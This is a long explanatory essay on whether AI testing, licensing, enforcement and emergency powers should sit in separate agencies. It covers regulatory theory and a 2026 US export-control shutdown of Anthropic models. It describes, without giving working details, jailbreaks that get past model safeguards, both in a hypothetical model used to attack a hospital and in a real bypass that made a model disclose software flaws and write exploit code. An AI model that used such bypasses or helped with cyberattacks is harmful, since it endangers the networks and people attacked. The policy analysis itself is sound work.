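# Separation of Powers in AI Regulation: Should Testing, Licensing and Emergency Response Sit in Separate Agencies?

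## The four jobs of an AI regulator and what it means to separate them

A government that oversees advanced artificial intelligence has four jobs to assign: testing models; deciding which test results are good enough; granting or refusing permission and punishing developers who break the rules; and restricting a model within hours if it turns out to be dangerous. A legislature can give all four to one agency or divide them among several, and the debate over which is better is known as separation of powers in AI regulation. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws define by the computing power or money used in training, by the developer's revenue or by measured capability.

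Early proposals gave all the jobs to one agency. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the country needed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, revoke licences and "ensure compliance with safety standards", according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023). Guha, Lawrence and colleagues advised against an AI super-agency in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from about the same time. By mid-2026 people were debating proposals that involved several bodies, and which powers each body should hold.

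### One model, from test to recall

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has just finished training a model called Heron, which is very good at finding flaws in software. That skill is useful both to people who defend computer networks and to those who attack them, so Larkfield has trained Heron to refuse requests that look like attacks. The company wants to release it in a month.

Evaluation, or testing, means finding out what Heron can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The testers' conclusions are as factual as their methods allow: this version of Heron broke into 14 of 20 practice networks, and a team of three needed nine hours to get past its refusals. Testers need the model itself, preferably with a second copy that lacks the safeguards, plus logs and some account of the training, all of which Larkfield holds. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional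 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing and what the public hears about it.

Testers also have little time. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a Google proposal under which developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that the leading companies release models about every two months on average, so a test that took half a year would cover a model that Larkfield had already replaced. Even a test finished on time covers only the version tested. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that test results for frontier models carry unreported uncertainty.

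Standard-setting means deciding which tests count and what result or safeguard is good enough. Until someone has done that, a result of fourteen networks out of twenty is neither a pass nor a fail. The work is partly technical, but it also involves deciding how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a useful product, which no test can settle. The people who set standards need to know about every developer's models, and they should finish before Heron exists so that Larkfield knows what it has to meet. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator revise minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' published commitments, outside research and its own examiners' findings.

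ARI also draws a useful distinction between compliance, which is whether Larkfield keeps to its published safety plan, and adequacy, which is whether the plan is good enough. Accredited private verifiers might one day check compliance, but ARI would never let the government delegate the judgement of adequacy. Testing and standard-setting are harder to separate in practice, because whoever picks the twenty practice networks also decides part of what Heron must pass.

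Licensing means that a developer needs permission to release a model, or to operate as a developer, and that an official can refuse or withdraw that permission. Enforcement means investigating breaches of the rules and imposing or seeking penalties. The official who decides whether Heron can be released compares the test report with the standard, but also needs to know how Larkfield behaves. ARI notes that tests can expose a model that crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing. An inspection of the company can also show that tests never took place. The release decision has to come within days or weeks, but a contested penalty can take far longer because the company will want a hearing.

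The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributes the strength of the US Food and Drug Administration to the rule that a company cannot market a drug without its approval. Fines are weaker because the largest technology firms can budget for them. Many governments regulate without requiring approval. Disclosure, registration and auditing, which Guha and colleagues examine alongside licensing, can all operate without anyone having the power to refuse approval. Suppose, though, that Heron's official has that power and approves the model's release on condition that its refusals stay switched on.

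Seven weeks later a stranger posts a paragraph of text that switches them off, and that night somebody uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers. Emergency power is the authority to restrict a model immediately, before the ordinary procedure has run. Whoever holds it has hours or less to decide how much to stop (one feature, one country or the whole model) on incomplete and perhaps secret evidence, and must later decide when Heron may come back. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take down a model, according to an Axios report cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

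Perez reviewed forty laws, technical standards and company frameworks on AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified when operation may resume. Regulators sometimes stop AI systems using powers meant for other purposes. In 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the national data protection authority, one of the cases in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026).

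Perez compares two approaches in older US law. A workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an order itself when a lawsuit is impracticable, and the order lasts up to sixty days. ARI would combine the two approaches for AI. A senior official's order would be binding immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

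Some proposals divide these jobs differently. Nguyen and colleagues would separate writing the safety specifications, building shared test equipment and running the tests, and would fund the specifications and the equipment from different sources. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would separate the staff who design tests from the enforcement staff who carry them out. Both proposals divide evaluation itself, which suggests that the tester's job is less unified than it looks.

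### A phrase borrowed from constitutions

Separation of powers ordinarily describes a constitution in which a legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out and courts judge disputes. A single regulatory agency, however, may write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and then judge the case. Law & Liberty's *Combining Executive and Judicial Power* calls this combination "a separation of powers monstrosity". Several Supreme Court justices and prominent scholars hold, according to Herz and Stack (2022), that the US Constitution forbids any one official or body inside the executive branch to hold more than one of the three kinds of power. Herz and Stack call this view the "anti-accumulation principle".

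In US law, due process does not prevent one agency from investigating, prosecuting and judging, as *Separation of Functions* (1984) explains. In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies. The Court treated writing binding regulations, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court all as executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

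In the United States, splitting up an AI regulator is mostly a choice for Congress, which would usually be dividing work among agencies of one executive. This weakens the analogy to the constitutional separation of powers. A federal court can rule against a president because the president cannot dismiss its judges, but two agencies lack that independence if the same president can dismiss both of their heads.

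### How far apart

The mildest arrangement is internal separation, in which two jobs stay in one agency but go to different staff, with rules on contact between them. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, the law restricts how far staff who argue one side of a case may take part in deciding it. The separation does not extend to the agency's heads, who oversee both the staff who judge and the staff who prosecute through separate chains of command. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, shows in *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986) that this is typical of US agencies.

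Two jobs can also sit in one department under different heads and with different budgets. The US Commerce Department houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and also the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. CAISI's staff can examine a model, while the bureau's can restrict who may receive it, and both groups answer to the same secretary. (CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, but most of the literature predates the change.)

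Congress chose separate agencies for workplace safety. Since 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, has written the standards, inspected workplaces and brought complaints against employers, while a separate three-member commission has judged the complaints. This is structural separation, in which the agencies have different heads, budgets and legal mandates. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) studied the arrangement and could not establish that it was fairer than keeping everything in one agency. It did find needless conflict between the two bodies over whose reading of the law should prevail, because Congress had not made that clear. A 1977 mine-safety law divided the work in the same way and largely avoided this conflict.

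Some powers lie outside the executive altogether. The Secretary of Labor, for example, must ask a court before closing a dangerous workplace. Private bodies can also hold such powers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation funded by the brokerage industry, writes and enforces binding rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

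An organisation chart is only a rough guide to how separate these jobs are. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on regulatory agencies, point out that separate offices, different professional backgrounds or unconnected computer systems can divide an agency that is formally a single body.

### Separate from one another, independent of whom?

Carrigan and Poole distinguish a regulator's horizontal dimension, which is the range of its tasks, from its vertical dimension, which is its relation to the politicians above it. Separation concerns the horizontal dimension. Independence, by which they mean insulation from the direction of elected officials, concerns the vertical one. A body that tests AI also needs protection from the companies whose models it tests, and perhaps from a sister agency that would prefer a particular result, so calling it "independent"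 is unclear without specifying from whom.

Legislators try to make regulators independent of politicians through fixed terms, multi-member boards, a bar on dismissal without good cause, and income that does not pass through the annual budget. None of these guarantees independence, and Carrigan and Poole stress that an agency's actual independence often differs from its formal independence.

The Federal Trade Commission shows how loosely the separation of functions is tied to independence from the president. It combines writing rules, bringing lawsuits and judging cases in-house, yet from 1935 a Supreme Court precedent protected its commissioners from being dismissed at will by the president. The Court ended that protection in *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, but on the same day upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. OSHA and its review commission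 are the reverse case. The ruling leaves their division of labour intact, but by the Congressional Research Service's reading, the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of US boards and commissions at will. The same president may therefore be able to replace the heads of two agencies whose functions are well separated.

Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one US agency over another as a supervisor of AI, and looks instead to a private body modeled on FINRA, whose board the president could not dismiss. Such a body would be more independent of the president but somewhat less independent of the industry, which would elect a minority of the board. The risk is capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates or a political patron instead of its mandate. The size of that risk is hard to judge. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic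 evidence for the common claim that industry fees cause capture, and add that independence from politicians can protect a regulator when industry has captured the politicians.

Private testers face a similar problem. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that no organisation should audit a model after providing services to its developer.

### Advice and veto

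Suppose that separate agencies test and license Heron, and that the testers think the model should not be released. Their report is only advice if the licensing office can read it and release Heron anyway, but they have a veto if the release requires their signature.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, both advise and support other bodies. In Thomas's design, by contrast, the government supervisor would have a veto, since no rule written by the private body could take effect without its approval. Kalkar and colleagues deliberately give testers an advisory role. The testers' findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts and insurers decide what to do about them.

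Even when testing is compulsory, its results may be only advisory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which every covered model would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the release. Developers could also release a model once a deadline had passed, even if CAISI had not finished, so the number of models fully evaluated before release would depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

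The default when nobody acts therefore deserves as much attention as who signs. Under that deadline, the model can be released if its test is unfinished. Under ARI's 72-hour rule, the government loses its recall order if it fails to go to court. The first default applies before Heron's release and the second after it, but both favour the developer over an understaffed office.

Nuclear regulators, central banks and courts have worked under such arrangements for far longer than AI testers have. Using any of them as evidence requires knowing which jobs the legislature split, from whom each body was independent, and what happened afterwards. The effect of the split is the hardest of these to establish. Carrigan and Poole record that breaking up the agency responsible was the consensus recommendation after several disasters in regulated industries. An industry that has just had a disaster may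 grow more careful whatever happens to its regulator, so any later improvement may not be due to the split.

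## The arguments for and against separate agencies

Most of the theory about dividing regulators is older than the debate about AI. Economists developed much of it with public services such as gas and electricity in mind, and lawyers used it to explain failures in the management of public land. The theory gives reasons to expect both benefits and harms from separation, but each reason rests on premises that may not hold for AI.

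### Goals that are hard to measure

Suppose Congress tells one agency both to approve models quickly and to keep dangerous ones off the market. People can count the days Larkfield waited for a decision on Heron, but not the attacks that a refusal would have prevented. In a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, a worker who has several tasks and is paid for measured results concentrates on whatever is easy to measure. The worker neglects the other tasks most when the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes another harder. When tasks are complements, effort on one makes another easier, so the worker has a reason to do both.

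*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the model to government agencies, which are rewarded and punished through budgets, jurisdiction and unpleasant oversight hearings. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the staff are honest and share Congress's aims, so long as Congress cannot be sure of that and therefore rewards what it can see. Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which knew far more about its timber output than about its wildlife. Biber reports that the remedy economists and political scientists propose most often is to give the neglected goal to its own agency.

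Separating agencies may also improve the search for evidence. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which the government can reward investigators only according to the decision it reaches. An investigator who has found evidence for approving an AI system then gains nothing by looking for evidence against it, because conflicting evidence would lead to no decision and a smaller reward. Two investigators with opposite assignments would both keep looking. This favours having testers whose only job is to find an AI system's faults. Laffont adds that only evidence can settle whether the better incentives make up for the lost coordination.

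Both arguments hold only if the goals conflict. Promoting the AI industry can plainly conflict with policing it. But testing, standard-setting and enforcement seem more likely to support each other, since a good test of Heron makes it easier to write a sensible standard and to prove a breach. The arguments are therefore a stronger case for a regulator with no duty to promote the industry than for four regulators.

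Some conflicts would also remain after any split. An agency deciding on a licence must weigh speed against caution, as the US drug regulator does, so Congress cannot assign speed to one agency and caution to another. Biber argues similarly that separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would need a coordinator, who would face all the same conflicting goals. Politicians may also want an agency to neglect some of its goals. Congress kept asking the Forest Service for more timber, and splitting up the agency would not have changed what Congress rewarded.

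### Judging one's own approval

Seven weeks after approving Heron, the licensing official has to decide whether it is unsafe. Finding it unsafe would mean admitting that the approval may have been a mistake, so the official may explain the warning away or ask for more evidence than someone who had no part in the approval would. This argument assumes that people blame officials more for bad approvals than for slow corrections, and that the official controls the evidence. If exposure is likely, the incentive may reverse, because an official caught hiding a fault is in worse trouble than one who reports it early.

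The reluctance is also personal, so using different staff in the same agency might be enough, unless the agency's head has a reputation at stake too. Separating testing from licensing does not help, because the testers who passed Heron have as much to be embarrassed about as the official who licensed it. The useful division is between the people who judged the model before its release and those who investigate it afterwards.

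Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, also favor this division, but as a way to prevent bribery. In their model, a firm chooses whether to take costly care, and officials may inspect it before an accident or investigate after one. If the same official does both, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions, which is cheaper because large bribes are disproportionately hard to transfer. If the roles are separate, the inspector and the firm risk having their deal uncovered by the investigator. This makes corruption less expensive for the government to prevent, so it can use both kinds of monitoring more often. The result depends on officials being corruptible, so it doesn't support the idea that honest officials are too embarrassed to correct themselves. That idea remains plausible but needs its own evidence.

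### Two regulators and one bribe

The best-known economic argument for separation is also about corruption. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can make capture harder. The regulated firm is usually a monopoly that knows its own costs while the government does not. If the firm can supply a service for $6 a unit but convinces the government that it needs $8, it keeps an extra $2 on every unit. A regulator who discovers the true cost can report it, or keep quiet in return for a share of the $2. To get an honest report, the government has to pay the regulator at least as much as the regulator would gain by keeping quiet.

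If two regulators share the job and have different sources of information, one regulator's silence is worth less to the firm because the other may talk. Neither regulator knows what the other has found, which makes it hard to set a price for silence. Laffont and Martimort's result assumes that regulators make only offers the firm would accept whatever it privately knows.

A frontier developer trying to corrupt a regulator would want to hide what it knows about its model's dangers, and would more plausibly offer an official a future job than cash. If separate agencies handle testing and licensing, the tester cannot grant a licence and the licensing official cannot suppress the test results, so each can offer the developer less in return than an official who controls both.

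Laffont acknowledged that the main weakness of these models is their assumption that separate regulators will not collude. Two regulators who cooperate perfectly are in effect one regulator. A government can make collusion harder by keeping each regulator from learning what the other knows, but this would also stop a tester's warning from reaching the licensing office. An AI regulator could protect against both collusion and blocked warnings by publishing test results to everyone at once, except where the results would help an attacker.

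Separation may even increase corruption. In a 1993 model by Shleifer and Vishny, several officials control the same firm and each demands a bribe without regard to the others, so the total is excessive. Hiriart and colleagues concede that this argument might be convincing where institutions are weak, but object that the government has no chance to respond in the model. Laffont himself called the capture arguments for dividing regulators by function "ambiguous in the general case".

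Critics of separation argue the opposite, that small agencies are easier to capture. A narrow agency deals with only a few companies and may have to hire from them. The R Street Institute's 2023 essay *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* puts the risk highest for regulators of a single industry, partly because agency and industry share an interest in not being disrupted. That would apply to one large AI regulator as much as to three small ones. A split changes how many agencies a developer has to win over. Larkfield must capture every agency if Heron needs approval from all of them, but only the weakest if approval from any one is enough.

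### The arithmetic of a second signature

The same difference matters when everyone is honest but makes mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations by how they combine fallible judgements. They call an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs every reviewer's approval to go ahead, and a polyarchy if one reviewer's approval is enough.

Suppose a single reviewer wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If two independent reviewers must both approve a model, a dangerous one gets through only when both err, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous models pass. But a safe model is blocked if either reviewer errs, so 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of safe models are blocked. If approval from either reviewer is enough, 19% of dangerous models pass and 1% of safe models are blocked.

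| Rule | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Either may approve, independent errors | 19% | 1% |
| Both must approve, errors correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |

Each rule reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so neither is more accurate overall. The better choice depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If five of 100 models are dangerous, then on average, requiring a second approval keeps 0.45 more dangerous models off the market and blocks 8.55 more safe ones. The second approval is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. If each reviewer is more lenient, passing 30% of dangerous models while still blocking 10% of safe ones, that threshold falls to about eight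 times. Laffont works through the general formula and concludes that requiring both approvals suits decisions that could threaten society, such as those on public health or security.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Let *r* be the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the reviewers always err together, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for dangerous and safe models. When both reviewers must approve, the share of dangerous models passed is 0.01 + 0.09*r* and the share of safe models blocked is 0.19 − 0.09*r*. At *r* = 1 both shares are 10%, the same as with one reviewer.

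Several features of AI testing raise *r*. If both agencies use the same twenty practice networks, both will miss any skill that those networks do not bring out. Few people can test frontier models, so the two staffs may have trained in the same laboratories and picked up the same assumptions about where to look. Much of the evidence also comes from the developer. If Larkfield gives both agencies logs that leave out a failure, or a version of Heron that differs from the one it releases, even careful reviews will go wrong in the same way. A second reviewer who has read the first one's favourable report may also check less thoroughly.

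Correlation between the agencies' errors reduces the benefits and harms of a second signature in the same proportion, but the second agency costs as much to run as before. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines the trade-off between the gains from more extensive evaluation and its cost. For AI, a large part of the resources a second agency needs is experts' time. If putting all the experts in one agency cut both of its error rates to 5%, it would pass 5% of dangerous models and block 5% of safe ones. Two weaker agencies with a correlation of 0.5 would pass 5.5% of dangerous models and block 14.5% of safe ones. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that the number of signatures matters less than whether the second reviewer has different tests and sources of evidence.

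Similar evidence can still help a government catch a regulator who hides something. Laffont describes yardstick competition, in which a government compares the reports of regulators who observe related facts. This works best when the regulators are looking at much the same thing, whereas a useful second opinion requires different evidence.

### Confirming an emergency

Requiring another body to confirm the facts before an emergency order takes effect differs from the previous safeguard because the two signatures are needed to stop a model. With the 10% error rates, one official acting alone stops 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a second independent official has to agree, only 1% of safe models go offline by mistake, but 19% of dangerous ones stay in use. Advance confirmation therefore protects developers and users from false alarms but increases the risk to the public.

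Requiring a second body to confirm the decision may still make sense if the main fear is abuse, for example a president who shuts down a company's model to punish the company. The confirming body must be independent of the president, or its agreement offers little protection. It also needs its own access to the evidence, some of which may be secret, because if it sees only what the first official chooses to show it, it will repeat that official's mistakes.

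Under ARI's 72-hour rule, a court confirms an order after it is issued rather than before. A dangerous model is therefore offline while the judge considers the case, and a mistaken order does three days of damage. Judges will sometimes release a model that officials were right to stop, but they will have three more days of evidence than the officials had. The objection that court confirmation is too slow is strong if confirmation must come before the order, but fairly weak if it comes afterwards, provided the confirming body can understand a technical case in three days.

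### Experts, information and time

Laffont advised developing countries to begin with fairly centralised regulation, because trained regulators were so scarce, and to divide it as expertise grew. A rich country can face the same shortage when the subject is new. Guha and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no US agency had the position or the resources to audit AI. CAISI now does some of that work, but every additional agency with its own testers would recruit from the same few people.

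How much this matters depends on which jobs a legislature divides. Running an attack on Heron and prosecuting Larkfield call for different professions, so an enforcement agency staffed mainly by lawyers takes few people away from the testers, while a licensing office that builds its own laboratory takes many. Biber also sees a possible advantage in small agencies, because a single core mission can make it easier to hire and train the right specialists. The agencies could share testers instead, but that would raise *r*.

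Handovers also take time. If a developer submits a model thirty days before release, a three-week test followed by a separate three-week review will miss the date. The two could run side by side, but then the licensing agency would start work without the test results. Handovers may also lose information. A tester who spent a month trying to break Heron knows which failures looked alarming and which looked like accidents, and a written report may not convey that to the licensing agency. Departments within a single agency lose information in the same way, so the fair comparison is between two poorly connected agencies and an equally large single agency with its own internal divisions.

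### Gaps, overlaps and unheeded advice

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) treats coordination as the central difficulty when Congress divides a problem among agencies. Each agency may leave a task to another, or they may work against each other and waste the specialised knowledge that justified having several agencies. For example, if Heron's safeguards fail because of something a cloud company did, the licensing agency may treat the failure as a computer security problem, while the security agency may treat it as a licensing problem.

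Even so, Freeman and Rossi do not recommend merging agencies as a general solution, arguing that divided authority is too common and persistent in the American system for consolidation to get rid of the problems. They prefer tools that make agencies deal with one another: duties to consult, duties to reply publicly to another agency's comments, signed agreements, jointly written rules, and in some cases a requirement that the second agency concur. They consider the president's leadership crucial to making these tools work. This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to separate AI agencies to limit the president's influence, because the president is also best placed to make them cooperate.

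Gaps are also more common under some divisions of authority than others. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) distinguishes three choices that reformers tend to conflate. They are whether authority is centralised or spread among several bodies, whether the bodies' powers overlap or are distinct, and whether the bodies must coordinate or may act alone. A responsibility falls into a gap when several bodies have distinct powers and no duty to coordinate. Two agencies that can both stop Heron leave a smaller gap, although Larkfield may have to satisfy both. The Regulatory Review's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, which summarises a later book by Camacho and Glicksman, accepts that overlap can raise costs for agencies and companies but credits it with reducing under-regulation and capture. It also suggests that agencies are less prone to groupthink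 when they don't coordinate, which means a lower *r* in the arithmetic above.

A separate tester may do its work well and still have no effect if the licensing office ignores its findings. Biber calls an agency that can only advise another a "lobbyist", because it has to rely on persuasion and political pressure, and calls one with a veto a "regulator". Under the US Endangered Species Act, for instance, private citizens can sue other agencies to enforce the wildlife agency's findings.

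The power to block is more likely than advice to change behaviour, but enforcing it takes either the president's time or a good deal of litigation. Advice takes less effort but is easy to disregard. A duty to publish the advice and answer it lies between the two. In Biber's framework, it also gives Congress a visible record of the hard-to-measure goal, so that Congress can begin to reward it.

### Whether to create an AI agency at all

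Some critics do not want a new AI regulator, divided or not. The R Street Institute argues that the reason to create an agency is to gather expertise that exists nowhere else. Engineers may share a body of knowledge about AI, but judging whether a use of it is acceptable takes knowledge of fields such as transport, policing or music, which dozens of existing agencies already have. Several of these agencies can also recall defective cars, drugs or consumer products. The institute warns that an agency in charge of every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator". It also argues that formal approval would be too slow for systems that companies update weekly or even daily, and that no audit can settle how to rank safety against privacy or accuracy.

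Guha and colleagues warned that rules for AI models may target the wrong thing. In 2023 a widely reported study suggested that chatbots could help students start a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar guidance, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good than controls on models. They also feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. They favoured reporting of harmful incidents and government oversight of outside auditors rather than an AI super-agency.

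These arguments are strongest against a regulator of AI in general. Heron can break into networks before anyone has put it to a particular use, and a regulator of cars or medicines has no reason to test for that ability. The Wikipedia comparison covered the models of 2023, and somebody would have to repeat it for each new generation, which is a job for a government tester. The R Street Institute concedes that collecting technical expertise in one place may have some advantage. That concession supports a divided design, in which one body tests models and many existing agencies decide what to do about the results.

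Camacho and Glicksman provide the general reasoning behind such a design. They advise legislators to allocate authority function by function, because the best arrangement for gathering information may not be the best for carrying out a programme. Two agencies that deal with the same companies do not duplicate each other if one collects facts and the other sets rules. They insist that the best allocation depends on context, so their framework does not determine in advance who should license Heron. It does imply that a separate licensing office needs its own justification, even where there is a good argument for a separate tester.

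### What the older institutions can test

Accident rates are a poor guide to whether splitting up a regulator worked, partly because disasters are rare. An agency's decisions provide better evidence: how often it refused or reversed something, whose advice it overrode, and what inquiries later found in its files.

| Argument | What a split should lead to if the argument is right | What would count against it |
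|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals crowd out safety | Safety officials refuse and delay more often once they no longer promote the industry | They behave as before, because politicians still reward speed |
| Officials protect their own approvals | Outside investigators fault the regulator's earlier decisions more often than its own staff did | In-house investigators with protected jobs are just as critical |
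| Two regulators are harder to capture | Favours to companies become rarer where the agencies have separate information and separate patrons | Companies or politicians win over both agencies together |
| A second signature catches errors | The agencies stop more dangerous products and also more safe ones | Reviewers who share tests and data almost always agree |
| Another body should confirm emergencies | Officials issue fewer unjustified orders, and the confirming body overturns some | The confirming body approves everything, or acts too late |
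| Experts are too scarce to divide | Small agencies leave posts empty and lean on industry's analysis | A narrow mission attracts specialists whom a large agency could not hire |
| Information and responsibility fall between agencies | Inquiries find that one agency held a warning that another needed | Warnings go astray as often inside single agencies |
| Advisers without power do not matter | Decision-makers override advice at little cost to themselves | Published advice changes decisions without a veto |

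## The US emergency order of June 2026 and the security task force that followed

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the company switched them off worldwide for 18 days. This was the clearest test so far of emergency power over AI. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, describes it as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use. Ten days before the restrictions, President Trump had signed an order setting up a quite different process.

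### The plan of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks) are jointly responsible for building a testing scheme. They had until 1 August to produce a classified test of cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". By the same date they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

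The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting several other officials. The Commerce Department is only consulted. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The order's section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. That wording limits only the new scheme, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, so an official with an older power could still demand a licence. The order also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out while the testers and the developer disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order neither defines a covered model nor provides new money.

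### From Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, before the emergency order and the task force, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations that defend computer networks. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had all helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

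Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, then found a narrower method of getting Fable to point out software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) identifies his contact as the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that reason.

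Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true if officials argued with the company about the bypass for hours before giving it the 90-minute deadline.

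The letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Lutnick also threatened prosecution, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

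The order's scope fits the legal power behind it better than it fits the danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, but export law reaches only foreigners. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the weakness Amazon reported was in Fable's additional safeguards.

### The case for the order and the case against it

Officials gave the press at least three reasons. The first was the bypass. The second came from an administration official, who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access*, 2026). The third, which Semafor reported from unnamed sources, was a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said nobody from the White House had raised it with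 the company.

Each reason implies a different condition for ending the order. Anthropic could repair the bypass if that was the problem, but could do little except wait if the problem was weak government networks. The letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The case for acting fast remains serious. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out an export lawyer's view that if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the export and settle the technical merits afterwards. An official also told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none was more capable than Mythos. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials who had just learned of a gap in the safeguards had reason to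 worry about what else users might be able to get from the model through it.

Anthropic replied that very little had got past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing unusual, but weaker evidence about what a persistent attacker might have obtained next. It also comes from a company that wanted to redeploy its product, although the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so a recall for each one would halt nearly all new releases.

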